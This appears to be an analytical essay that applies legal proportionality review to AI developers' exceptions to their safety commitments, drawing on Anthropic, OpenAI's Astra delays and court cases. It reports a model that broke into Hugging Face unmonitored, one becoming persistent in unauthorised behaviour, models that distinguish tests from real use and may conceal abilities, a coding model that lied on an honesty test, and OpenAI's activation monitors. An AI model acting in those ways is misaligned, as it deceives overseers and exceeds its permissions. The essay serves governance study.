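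When it announced the change in February 2026, Anthropic also gave reasons from its own experience. Tests had often failed to settle whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some safeguards for future models might be beyond what any single company could achieve. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

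These reasons support some exceptions better than others. Anthropic also reported that it had introduced its existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse on its own and "at reasonable costs". A developer that wants to drop a safeguard of this kind therefore cannot easily argue that it is too expensive unless rivals adopt it too.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defends it partly on other grounds. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thinks that while the evidence of danger remains ambiguous, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and probably wouldn't bring about regulation. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future situation, but he opposes promising it in advance because he doubts that anyone can specify that situation now.

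Karnofsky also says that, under the old promise, Anthropic might have had to halt development at great cost if it had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes him on the "enormous amount of pressure" this created to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. This is a good argument against letting a company's own staff decide whether a costly duty applies, but an exception for rivals' conduct would instead give staff a reason to find that a rival's model was dangerous and badly protected.

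But every competitor can make the same argument, pointing to the others and sincerely believing that it is the careful one. If reviewers accepted the argument from all of them, no safeguards would survive, even those every developer would have kept if the others had. An agreement among developers might prevent this, but separate exceptions would make it worse. According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who fund frontier training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns, so even a company founded for safety would have to behave like one that maximises profit.

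Karnofsky answers part of this by denying that the industry is now in a prisoner's dilemma, where every company would prefer that all of them held back but each gains by going ahead. If some rivals do not want mutual restraint, refusing an exception to a careful developer does not preserve it. But this is a factual claim about particular companies, which he chose not to name. A developer that relies on this claim in a request should have to name the companies, at least to the reviewer, and give its evidence.

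An argument that every developer can make may still be true for one of them. The reviewer should therefore focus on the parts that a careless developer could not truthfully claim. These are whether the developer's safeguards would still be measurably better than the rival's after the change, whether other companies have used its safety research, and whether it has supported rules that would bind itself. The definition of marginal-risk analysis in Anthropic's policy also helps, because it refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A risk that a rival took in response to the developer's own release is not obviously unavoidable, and a separate rule could stop developers from relying on situations they helped to cause.

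### Detecting a pretext

A developer that asks for an exception will nearly always make money from it, whatever its other reasons. If any commercial motive disqualified a request, almost no request could succeed. The reviewer therefore needs a way to tell whether the stated reason is genuine or a pretext for making money.

The European Court of Human Rights faces a similar problem with governments. Article 18 of the European Convention forbids states to restrict rights for purposes other than those the Convention permits. In its guide to the article, updated in February 2026, the Court explains that mixed purposes are not in themselves a violation. It looks for the predominant purpose, the one that "truly actuated the authorities". A permitted aim may be present but "simply a cover" for another. The Court used to presume good faith and look for proof of bad faith. It now assesses the purpose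 objectively, which suits a reviewer of AI companies better because outsiders will seldom find a written admission of a pretext.

The predominant purpose can also change. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia*, the Court held that the predominant purpose of a continuing restriction must remain legitimate throughout, according to the case-law blog Strasbourg Observers (2017). Exceptions to safeguards usually continue over time too. If a developer relaxes a safeguard in March because a rival has none, and the rival adds one in June, the developer needs a new reason to keep the exception.

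The reviewer can ask whether the developer would have wanted this exception for the stated reason alone. Dates and the scope of the exception are useful evidence. If the sales department had promised customers a launch on May 1 before anyone at the company tested the rival's model, the rival's model probably didn't cause the decision. A developer worried about losing university biologists doesn't need to remove the safeguard for everyone.

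A changing explanation is another warning sign. Gallagher describes Google's release of an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, in February 2026. A spokesperson first said that Google's evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later added that the company had run more evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that Deep Think had been running on a new model. The explanation may have changed because of confusion rather than concealment, and Google was not invoking an exception. But the case shows why a reviewer should ask for the reason the company wrote down when it made the decision, as the Canadian rule on shifting purposes requires.

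Sometimes the reason given for an exception has little to do with the danger that the safeguard addresses. xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, the company released a coding model a week later that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. She replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, as coding models do. A model's purpose could justify an exception, but only if it reduced the danger that the threshold addressed.

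The company's other conduct may be the most revealing evidence. A developer that believes a rival has endangered the public should be telling the authorities. Under METR's original proposal for such policies, a company that went ahead because of others' behaviour was to tell its employees, board and government openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic has kept some of this idea in its Risk Reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes them as a way for the company to signal concern about risk across the industry. If a developer describes a grave danger in its request but a safe industry in its public statements, the reviewer should doubt the request.

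Even when a reviewer could reject an exception at a later stage, there is a reason to examine the developer's motive, because the same few developers will make further requests and the next reviewer will want to know whether the last reason was honest. Reviewers may still avoid the question, since accusing a company of pretext is unpleasant and often unnecessary. Strasbourg Observers (2026) reports on a disbarment in Azerbaijan in which the Court's majority accepted that the authorities had a legitimate aim, found violations anyway, and saw no need to rule separately on whether they had a hidden purpose under Article 18. Judges Ktistakis and Pavli dissented on both the aim and the refusal to examine the hidden purpose.

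### Proving the trigger

A request that relies on a rival also depends on facts about the rival. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicate in their frameworks that they consider marginal risk relative to competitors' models. To establish the trigger, a developer should have to produce evidence on four points:

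- **Availability.** Who can use the rival's model, since when, at what price, and whether they still can.
- **Capability.** Results for both models on the same dangerous tasks, from testers who put equal effort into getting the best performance out of each.
- **Safeguards.** Results of the same attempts to defeat both companies' protections, including the protections the developer wants to relax.
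- **Use.** Signs that the people the safeguard is meant to stop know of the rival's model and could use it.

Published documents will not settle the points about capability and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often they require evaluations and how complete their planned safeguards are. Two developers may therefore call models with quite different abilities "high risk". Public information about safeguards is also uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety group considers "any public evidence" of the safeguards on other companies' models. A rival that monitors its users carefully but publishes little about it would look less safe than it is.

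Direct testing is better but also has problems. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models against existing alternatives, as a marginal-risk argument requires. It also warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a rival's model might behave better under test than with a customer, or might conceal an ability. The developer should repeat the comparison whenever either company significantly changes its model or safeguards.

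The trigger is easiest to prove when the rival has published its model's weights, because anyone can download the model and try it. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its protections. The same framework uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate that if a model remains easy to trick into giving forbidden answers, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and that further training can weaken its protections again. The trigger is hardest to prove when the model is unreleased. Unless the rival cooperates or a government body with access confirms the facts, the developer will be relying on rumours, and the reviewer should find the trigger unproven.

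### Linking the relaxation to the aim

Once the developer has proved the trigger, it must show that relaxing the safeguard would help. The Canadian version of this stage is easy to pass. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the government need only show that it is "reasonable to suppose" that a limit may further its goal. Judges want scientific evidence where the connection can be measured, but will otherwise accept reason and logic.

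A reviewer who applied only the lenient part of this rule would approve almost any exception, since an extra sale may pay for some safety research. But many of these connections can be measured, so the developer should have to measure them. If the stated aim is to keep a careful developer at the frontier, the developer would need to show that the safeguard is causing it to lose customers or time, that relaxing the safeguard would win them back, that it would use the gain for safety, and that this would also reduce the risk from other developers. Customer correspondence could support the earlier claims, and binding spending plans could support the later ones. Relaxing a safeguard will not help a company that is behind because its model is worse.

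Relaxing the chosen safeguard must also help with the problem the developer cites. If a rival is ahead because it has no biology filter, weakening the protection of the developer's weights would not narrow the gap.

Developers tend to overlook that the availability of a rival's model reduces the benefits of an exception as well as its harms. If a developer argues that its relaxed model would help few attackers because they can already use the rival's, then honest users can probably use the rival's model too, and the exception would add less to their access. The reviewer should apply the same assumption about access when assessing benefits and harms. The exception could still bring a real benefit if the developer's model were much better at legitimate work, but the developer would need to explain why attackers wouldn't also find it more useful.

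### The arithmetic of marginal risk

These figures are invented to illustrate the method. A rival's model carries a 2% chance of causing severe harm within a year. The developer's own model carries a 0.1% chance with full safeguards and a 1% chance with relaxed ones. How much the exception adds to the total risk depends on how the two models' risks are related.

If they are independent, the chance that neither model causes harm is the product of the two separate chances of no harm. Writing *B* for the baseline risk from the rival and *A* for the developer's absolute risk, the total is:

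total risk = 1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *A*)

The total is 2.098% with full safeguards (1 − 0.98 × 0.999) and 2.98% with relaxed safeguards (1 − 0.98 × 0.99), so the exception increases it by about 42%.

At the other extreme, every attacker chooses the model with the weakest safeguards, which is the rival's, so nobody uses the developer's model for an attack and the total stays near 2%. Between these cases, some of the people who would attack with the developer's model would otherwise have used the rival's. If that is true of three quarters of the developer's risk, only a quarter of *A* is new.

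| How the risks are related | Total with full safeguards | Total with relaxed safeguards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.098% | 2.98% | about 42% |
| Three quarters would have happened through the rival | 2.025% | 2.245% | about 11% |
| Attackers always choose the weakest model | about 2% | about 2% | close to none |

The same exception can thus look harmless or serious even when people agree on how dangerous each model is. A developer that cites the bottom row needs evidence about which models attackers know of, whether they can tell which is weakest, and whether they switch when a company blocks their accounts. Some attackers would probably try several models. They might also use the developer's model for one step of an attack and the rival's for another, and then the two models together could be more dangerous than the separate figures indicate.

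Even if the bottom row is right, it holds only while the rival's model stays unchanged. Suppose the rival later adds safeguards that reduce its risk to 0.1%. The developer's relaxed model is now the weakest, and the total is about 1%. If the developer had kept its safeguards, the total would have fallen to about 0.1%. The argument is therefore stronger when the rival has released its weights, which it cannot take back, than when the rival runs the model on its own servers and could fix it next week.

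Suppose five developers facing the same rival all make the collective-action argument. Each has a 0.1% risk under full safeguards and a 1% risk under relaxed ones, and all the risks are independent. The total risk, including the rival's, is 2.49% if all five keep their safeguards and 6.80% if they all relax them, yet each exception adds less than 0.9 percentage points. The first developer to relax raises the total by about 35%, while the fifth raises it by only about 14%, because the others have already raised the baseline. A reviewer who looked only at the proportional increase would therefore find each request easier to approve than the last. The reviewer should calculate the total as if every developer in a similar position had received the same exception.

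A developer may reply that its place at the frontier will make its rivals safer. In the independent case, the relaxed model avoids raising the total risk only if the developer's influence cuts the rival's risk from 2% to about 1.11%, or by nearly half. That is a lot to expect from research and advocacy within a year. The developer could count benefits in later years, but it would then also have to count the added risk in those years, for as long as the exception lasts.

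The marginal-risk argument is therefore stronger for misuse than for misalignment. A person who wants to make a weapon can choose between models, so a rival's badly protected model may draw attackers away from the developer's. Misalignment involves no such choice, so a rival's misaligned model doesn't make the developer's any less likely to cause a disaster. The risks might still overlap if both companies trained their models in similar ways and the models failed in the same circumstances, but the developer would have to show this. Until it does, the reviewer should use the figure for independent risks, under which relaxing the safeguard raises the total risk by 42%.

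## Looking for a less harmful alternative

A developer that reaches the third stage has proved what its rival did and shown that relaxing a safeguard would serve an acceptable aim, but it may still have had a better option. In the Prussian case from 1886, the police could not make the landowner remove his post, because a lamp would protect passers-by just as well. The reviewer of an exception similarly looks for a step that gives the developer what it needs but takes less protection from the public. Neither OpenAI's clause on rivals nor Anthropic's policy requires the company to look for such a step, so the reviewer will have to insist that it does.

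### The procedure

A reviewer can work in four steps:

1. Write down the aim and how far the requested exception would achieve it.
2. List the alternatives, including keeping the safeguard.
3. Rate each one for how well it serves the aim, how much protection it costs, and whether the developer could really do it.
4. Reject the exception if an available alternative serves the aim as well and costs less protection.

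The second step is easy to get wrong because nobody in the Bavarian pharmacist's position is there to suggest milder measures. The developer knows its options best but gains nothing by listing good alternatives to the exception. The reviewer should therefore ask which options staff discussed before choosing the exception, and have outside specialists add to them.

If the developer refuses, the reviewer can follow the Supreme Court of Canada. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), the federal government defended a total ban on tobacco advertising but would not disclose its own study of the alternatives. Justice McLachlin found it hard not to infer that the study undercut the government's case, and the Court struck down the ban.

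Suppose again that a developer needs ten weeks to finish its biology safeguard. It wants to release its model to everyone without the safeguard, so that university biologists do not move to a rival's unmonitored model in the meantime.

| Option | Would it keep the biologists? | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone with no end date (the request) | Yes, if the safeguard is why they would leave | The most |
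| The same release, with the safeguard added after ten weeks | Equally well | Less, because the loss stops |
| Release to verified university laboratories only | Nearly as well, though some must wait for approval | Little, if the vetting works |
| Release to everyone with a crude filter | Partly, because it blocks some honest work | Little |
| Release to everyone with extra monitoring | Equally well, or nearly | Some, because monitoring may catch an attacker too late |
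| Waiting ten weeks | Poorly | None |

The end date is an easy case. The aim lasts for ten weeks, so an exception that ends then is enough to achieve it, and the reviewer can refuse the open-ended version without weighing its benefits against its harms. An end date achieves nothing, however, if the developer publishes the model's weights, because it cannot take them back. Release to verified laboratories is a harder and more typical case.

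### How good an alternative has to be

A few biologists will fail the developer's checks by mistake or give up while they wait. The developer can therefore say that vetted access serves its aim less well than open release, and it will be right. Write *E* for how well an option serves the aim and *L* for the protection it costs. On the strict reading of necessity, an alternative defeats the exception only if

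*E*(alternative) ≥ *E*(exception) and *L*(alternative) < *L*(exception).

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy defends a reading of this kind. He compares it to Pareto efficiency in economics, where one side becomes better off without the other becoming worse off. This reading is attractive because the reviewer only has to establish facts. But a determined developer can nearly always find some small respect in which an alternative is worse, so almost no alternative qualifies except narrowing an exception that is broader than its aim.

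The obvious fix is to allow a tolerance *t*, so that an alternative counts if *E*(alternative) ≥ *E*(exception) − *t*. Suppose open release would keep 100 biologists, and vetted access would keep 95 and remove nearly all the added danger. Most people would call the two roughly equal. If vetted access kept only 60, they would first want to know how much danger it removed, which means they would already be balancing. A reviewer could fix the tolerance in advance, say at a tenth of the aim, and apply it whatever the danger. That is more predictable, but choosing the tolerance still involves some weighing.

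David Bilchitz, a South African constitutional lawyer, addresses this problem in *Necessity and Proportionality* (2014). He thinks the strict reading leaves judges almost nothing to do at this stage, while a very loose reading would let them strike down a measure whenever they could imagine a gentler but less effective one. In his scheme, the judge first identifies the possible alternatives and keeps those that would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". The judge then works out how each would affect the right and decides whether one of them is preferable overall, which Bilchitz accepts involves some balancing. The Supreme Court of India drew on his scheme in its 2018 judgment on Aadhaar, the national identity system.

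Canadian judges also loosened this stage, but in the government's favour. In *Oakes*, decided in February 1986, they required the government to impair a right "as little as possible". That December, in *Edwards Books*, a case about Sunday closing, Chief Justice Dickson changed this to "as little as is reasonably possible". In *RJR-MacDonald*, McLachlin wrote that a law passes if it falls within a range of reasonable alternatives, even if a judge can think of a better-tailored one. Bilchitz, by contrast, would let a slightly less effective alternative defeat a measure. The Canadian judges gave legislatures this latitude largely because legislatures have to choose between competing social groups on uncertain evidence. A company deciding when to release its own product has a much weaker claim to it.

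*Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009) shows how much the outcome can depend on the standard an alternative must meet. Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence, and members of a Hutterite colony objected on religious grounds. They proposed licences without photographs, marked as not valid for identification. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada required an alternative to achieve the province's aim in a real and substantial manner, and rejected the proposal because any exemption would leave gaps in a database meant to prevent identity theft. Justice Abella, dissenting, pointed out that more than 700,000 people in Alberta had no licence and so were missing from the database anyway. The majority had defined the aim so strictly that no exemption could have met it, and a developer could do the same by insisting on keeping every biologist.

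World Trade Organization law only requires a country to consider alternatives that are "reasonably available". In *US–Gambling* (2005), the United States defended its ban on remote gambling services as necessary to protect public morals. A panel had faulted it for not first negotiating with Antigua, which brought the complaint. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, because talks with an uncertain outcome cannot be compared with a ban. It added that an alternative is not reasonably available if it is merely theoretical or imposes an undue burden, such as prohibitive cost or substantial technical difficulty. The complaining country has to name an alternative, and the defending country must then show why it is unsuitable.

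*Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007) concerned Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones and so add to the waste piles where mosquitoes breed. The European Communities suggested better collection and disposal instead. The Appellate Body replied that Brazil was already doing some of this, and that replacing one part of a policy with another would weaken the policy as a whole. It also noted that some disposal methods were costly or created other dangers.

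In both cases the defending country could choose how much protection to give its public, and an alternative had to reach that level. A developer should not have the same freedom to choose how fully it achieves its commercial or strategic aim, because it has already set the public's level of protection in its commitment and is now asking to go below it.

A sensible rule for safety exceptions would combine Bilchitz's standard with the WTO's limit. The reviewer should reject the exception if an available alternative would achieve the aim in a real and substantial way while clearly giving up less protection. If the alternative would sacrifice a large part of the aim or preserve only a little more protection, the reviewer should compare the two at the balancing stage. Either way, the reviewer should record how much of the aim the alternative would lose, so that others can see how much weighing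 went into the decision.

### What a developer can do instead

OpenAI's handling of its Astra models from August 2026 is the best available evidence of what the alternatives involve. The company did this to comply with its framework, not under an exception, and its actions show what a large developer can do when it wants to.

**Delay** does not reduce the public's protection. OpenAI paused training that included two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that GPT-6 Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI released the model on September 3, but later that month it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. That version had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was concerned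 about unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

**Access for vetted users** lets a developer serve the people it names in its aim without serving everyone. For example, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) describes OpenAI's limits on Astra's advanced cybersecurity features. The company intended to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work. Governments can also ask for restricted access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customer-by-customer approval.

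Vetting customers does much less against misalignment. OpenAI distinguished malicious users of Astra from unauthorised actions by the model itself, which can happen inside the company before any customer has access. If the safeguard at issue protects against the model's own actions, the reviewer should look for alternatives in how the company trains and contains the model.

**A narrower or temporary relaxation** keeps the safeguard wherever the aim doesn't require removing it. OpenAI's Astra already refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. A developer with an overcautious biology filter could likewise loosen it for laboratories with a verified need and leave it in place for everyone else.

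**Compensating safeguards** replace some of the lost protection. For Astra, OpenAI used detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. A developer cannot offer as compensation something its commitment already requires, which would be similar to the European Communities' mistake in the tyres case. The new safeguard must also cover the right model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

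**Notice to government** does not stop biologists from leaving, and the government's response is as uncertain as the outcome of the talks in *US–Gambling*. But officials might persuade the rival to add a safeguard, which would remove the reason for the exception. They can also help with testing, as government agencies were to do for Astra, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Because notice is easy to give but rarely enough alone, the reviewer should make it a condition of any exception, not a substitute for one.

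### What the alternatives cost

The developer will often reply that an alternative is too expensive. Under the WTO's standard, the developer would have to show that the cost was prohibitive. The Astra case gives some idea of the amounts involved.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% overhead. At that rate, tests that cost $10 million to run would need about $2 million more for monitoring. Constantin describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which is a little too high even for monitored work, because monitoring would take about a sixth of the combined total. Work that OpenAI doesn't monitor has no monitoring cost. The company said that the cost varied substantially between workloads, and that its separate work on securing research environments had brought "great cost and delays".

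Safeguards also burden honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks not directly related to security. A reviewer should count this burden when rating how well an alternative serves the aim, particularly if the aim is to give such users access.

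The competitive disadvantage is harder to judge. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic saw no need to pause, so OpenAI slowed down while at least one major rival did not. OpenAI's leaders later wrote that they had also paused the training and evaluation of their top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but they do not seem to have quantified it.

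Other evidence suggests that the earlier delay did OpenAI little commercial harm. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that about a week after Astra's release, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because demand for the model was straining its computing capacity. If OpenAI was turning customers away, it had probably not lost its market by releasing the model a few weeks late. The shortage does make monitoring more expensive, because the computing power used for monitoring cannot serve customers.

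A delay of several weeks and monitoring at this price were both reasonably available to a developer of OpenAI's size. A smaller company might be able to show that they would ruin it, but it should have to produce its accounts. The Astra delays are also little evidence of whether a safeguard that would take years to build is reasonably available.

### Agreements with rivals

A joint standard would address the cause of the problem, because if every leading developer kept the same biology safeguard, none could point to a less careful rival. Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists seven ways for developers to cooperate, including joint safety tests, incident reports, shared computing power, technical standards and an agreed pause when a model breaches a safety threshold. Felstead worries that antitrust law could deter even useful cooperation,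 whether or not a court would condemn it. An agreed pause, like the one Alaga and Schuett proposed, is especially risky because it could be treated as a restraint on output. Exchanging test results is less risky, though companies could still reveal commercially sensitive information.

Developers that agree to hold back together may also be protecting themselves from newer competitors, so a reviewer should check a joint standard for pretext as well. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. Later that month, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration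 called this request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One objected to ever offsetting harm to competition with gains in safety, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. If this expert is right, American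 antitrust judges cannot weigh safety against competition as a proportionality reviewer would, and an agreed pause will remain legally risky however much danger it averts.

Developers could start with less risky forms of cooperation. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation might be able to address safety within existing law. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. The company's more ambitious *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, followed on November 30. It proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. The company left open the exact threshold and how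 to pass the check (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

It is also unclear how developers would measure the limits. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed basing them on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first phase of training, and lower is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so they would appear closer to a limit than they were.

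On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that each company tests its models on its own private code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). He also argued that if developers limited only the first phase of training, they would expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity score, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, whereas neither of OpenAI's essays included outside checks.

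A developer with a ten-week problem cannot rely on a standard that its rivals have not accepted. Under the reasoning in *US–Gambling*, a reviewer should not treat the possibility that talks might succeed as a reason to reject the developer's request. But the reviewer can ask what the developer has done to make an agreement possible, such as seeking a business review letter or offering to run the same tests as its rivals. The reviewer can also make the exception end as soon as the rival accepts a comparable safeguard, whether through a joint standard or by its own choice.

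## Weighing what remains, and whether weighing gives a definite answer

An exception reaches the last stage only if nothing milder would serve its aim about as well. Suppose a developer fears losing 100 university biologists, and vetting is so slow that giving access only to verified laboratories would keep just 60 of them. Lifting the biology safeguard for everyone for ten weeks would keep all 100. The reviewer then has to decide whether keeping the other 40 is worth ten weeks without the safeguard. Robert Alexy devised the best-known method for making such comparisons, but his critics doubt that any method makes rational comparison possible.

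### The law of balancing and the weight formula

The method starts from what Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, calls the law of balancing. The more a measure damages one principle, the more important it has to be to fulfil the competing one. A judge rates the damage to one principle, then the importance of satisfying the other, and then decides whether that importance justifies the damage.

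Alexy defines the importance of the second principle as the damage it would suffer if the judge refused the measure and the state did not interfere with the first. Both ratings therefore measure damage, actual for the first principle and hypothetical for the second. For an exception, the reviewer rates how much protection the public would lose if the developer got the exception, and how much the exception's aim would suffer if the developer did not.

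He rates damage as light, moderate or serious, and illustrates the scale with German cases. The Federal Constitutional Court treated a duty to print health warnings on tobacco products as a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their trade. The health risks of smoking are great, so the court called the result obvious. A total ban on tobacco would have been a serious interference.

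A harder case concerned *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks. The constitutional judges rated the award as a serious interference with free expression, mainly because it might make the magazine's staff less willing to keep working as before. They rated the first insult as moderate at most, since the magazine had given joke birth names to several people and had called the federal president a "born Citizen". They therefore held that damages for the first insult were disproportionate. They found that the second insult was humiliating and did the officer serious harm, so they upheld the damages for it.

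Alexy then adds two further considerations and writes the whole comparison as a formula:

*W* = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

In a review of an exception, side 1 is the public's protection and side 2 is the developer's aim.

- ***I*₁** is the intensity of the interference, which here means how much protection the public would lose.
- ***I*₂** is how much the aim would suffer without the exception.
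- ***W*₁ and *W*₂** are the abstract weights, the importance of each principle apart from the case at hand. Alexy gives the right to life more abstract weight than the general freedom to act as one likes. García-Yzaguirre, in *Abstract Weight Revisited*, describes this weight as a priority that other considerations can defeat and that does not depend on how severe the interference is.
- ***R*₁ and *R*₂** are the reliability of the evidence about what the exception would do to each side.
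- ***W*** is the resulting weight of the public's protection in this case. Above 1 the exception fails, below 1 it passes, and at exactly 1 the two sides tie.

| Interference or abstract weight | Value | Reliability of the evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | Certain or reliable | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | Plausible | 1/2 |
| Serious | 4 | Not evidently false | 1/4 |

Each step on either scale doubles or halves the result. Alexy explains the doubling with an extreme case, life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street. He divides each of the three grades into three, which gives nine classes, and compares two ways of numbering them. The prisoner's freedom gets a weight of 8 if a judge numbers the classes 1 to 9 and subtracts, and 256 if the judge uses powers of two and divides. Alexy prefers powers of two because he thinks the force of a right increases faster than the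 interference does. He stops at nine classes because nobody could understand, or justify, a rating such as "seriously slightly moderate".

The formula can also be used to work backwards from a decision to the judgments behind it. When the German court upheld the ban on cannabis, it rated the evidence that the ban was necessary as only "maintainable", or 1/2. The danger to public health could rate no higher than serious, or 4, so the denominator could not exceed 2. The ban certainly restricted liberty, so *R*₁ was 1. Since the court upheld the ban, *W* cannot have been more than 1, so the court must have regarded the restriction of liberty as moderate at most. A reviewer can examine a developer's decision in the same way. If a developer went ahead on merely plausible evidence of a benefit, it must have thought that the public was losing no more than a moderate amount of protection, and the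 reviewer can ask whether it really believed that.

### How small changes reverse the result

Suppose the abstract weights are equal, so they cancel. A developer wants an exception that would seriously weaken the public's protection in return for a moderate gain.

| Protection lost (*I*₁) | Evidence of the loss (*R*₁) | Gain (*I*₂) | Evidence of the gain (*R*₂) | *W* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
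| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | Exception fails |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | Tie |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Exception passes |

The loss and the gain have the same ratings in all three rows. Only the evidence changes, by one step on each side, which is enough to turn a refusal into an approval. A reviewer could easily misjudge the evidence by one step on both sides.

The move from the first row to the second is particularly troubling because the evidence of danger has become weaker but the model is no safer. The evidence could be weaker because the developer ran fewer tests. A developer that knew its reviewer would use the formula might prefer not to find out how dangerous its model is.

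Alexy's second law of balancing suggests a remedy. The more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain the evidence for interfering must be. In the cannabis case, the loss of liberty counted as certain because a ban restricts people, whatever else follows from it. The public's loss of a safeguard is certain in the same sense. A reviewer could therefore set *R*₁ at 1 and account for the chance of harm when rating *I*₁. The three rows would then give 4, 4 and 2, and the exception would fail in all three.

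A developer could fairly object that a speculative danger would then count as much as a proven one. A reasonable compromise is to lower *R*₁ only if the developer has run the tests most likely to reveal the danger and the results were inconclusive. Anthropic's long laboratory trial, which did not settle whether its models were dangerous, might qualify, but quick tests of biological knowledge alone would not. The reviewer should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. An unlikely harm may deserve a lower *I*₁, but *R*₁ should fall only if the estimate of that likelihood is poor.

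The outcome can also depend on which numbers stand for the grades, even when the reviewer's judgements about the case stay the same. If a judge compares only two intensities, ranking the grades is enough, because any increasing numbers give the same winner. Once evidence enters the calculation, the reviewer also needs to know how far better evidence makes up for a smaller stake, and the ranking doesn't settle this. With Alexy's 1, 2 and 4, the second row of the table is a tie. If the grades of interference were 1, 2 and 3, *W* would be 0.75 and the exception would pass. If they were 1, 3 and 9, *W* would be 1.5 and the exception would fail.

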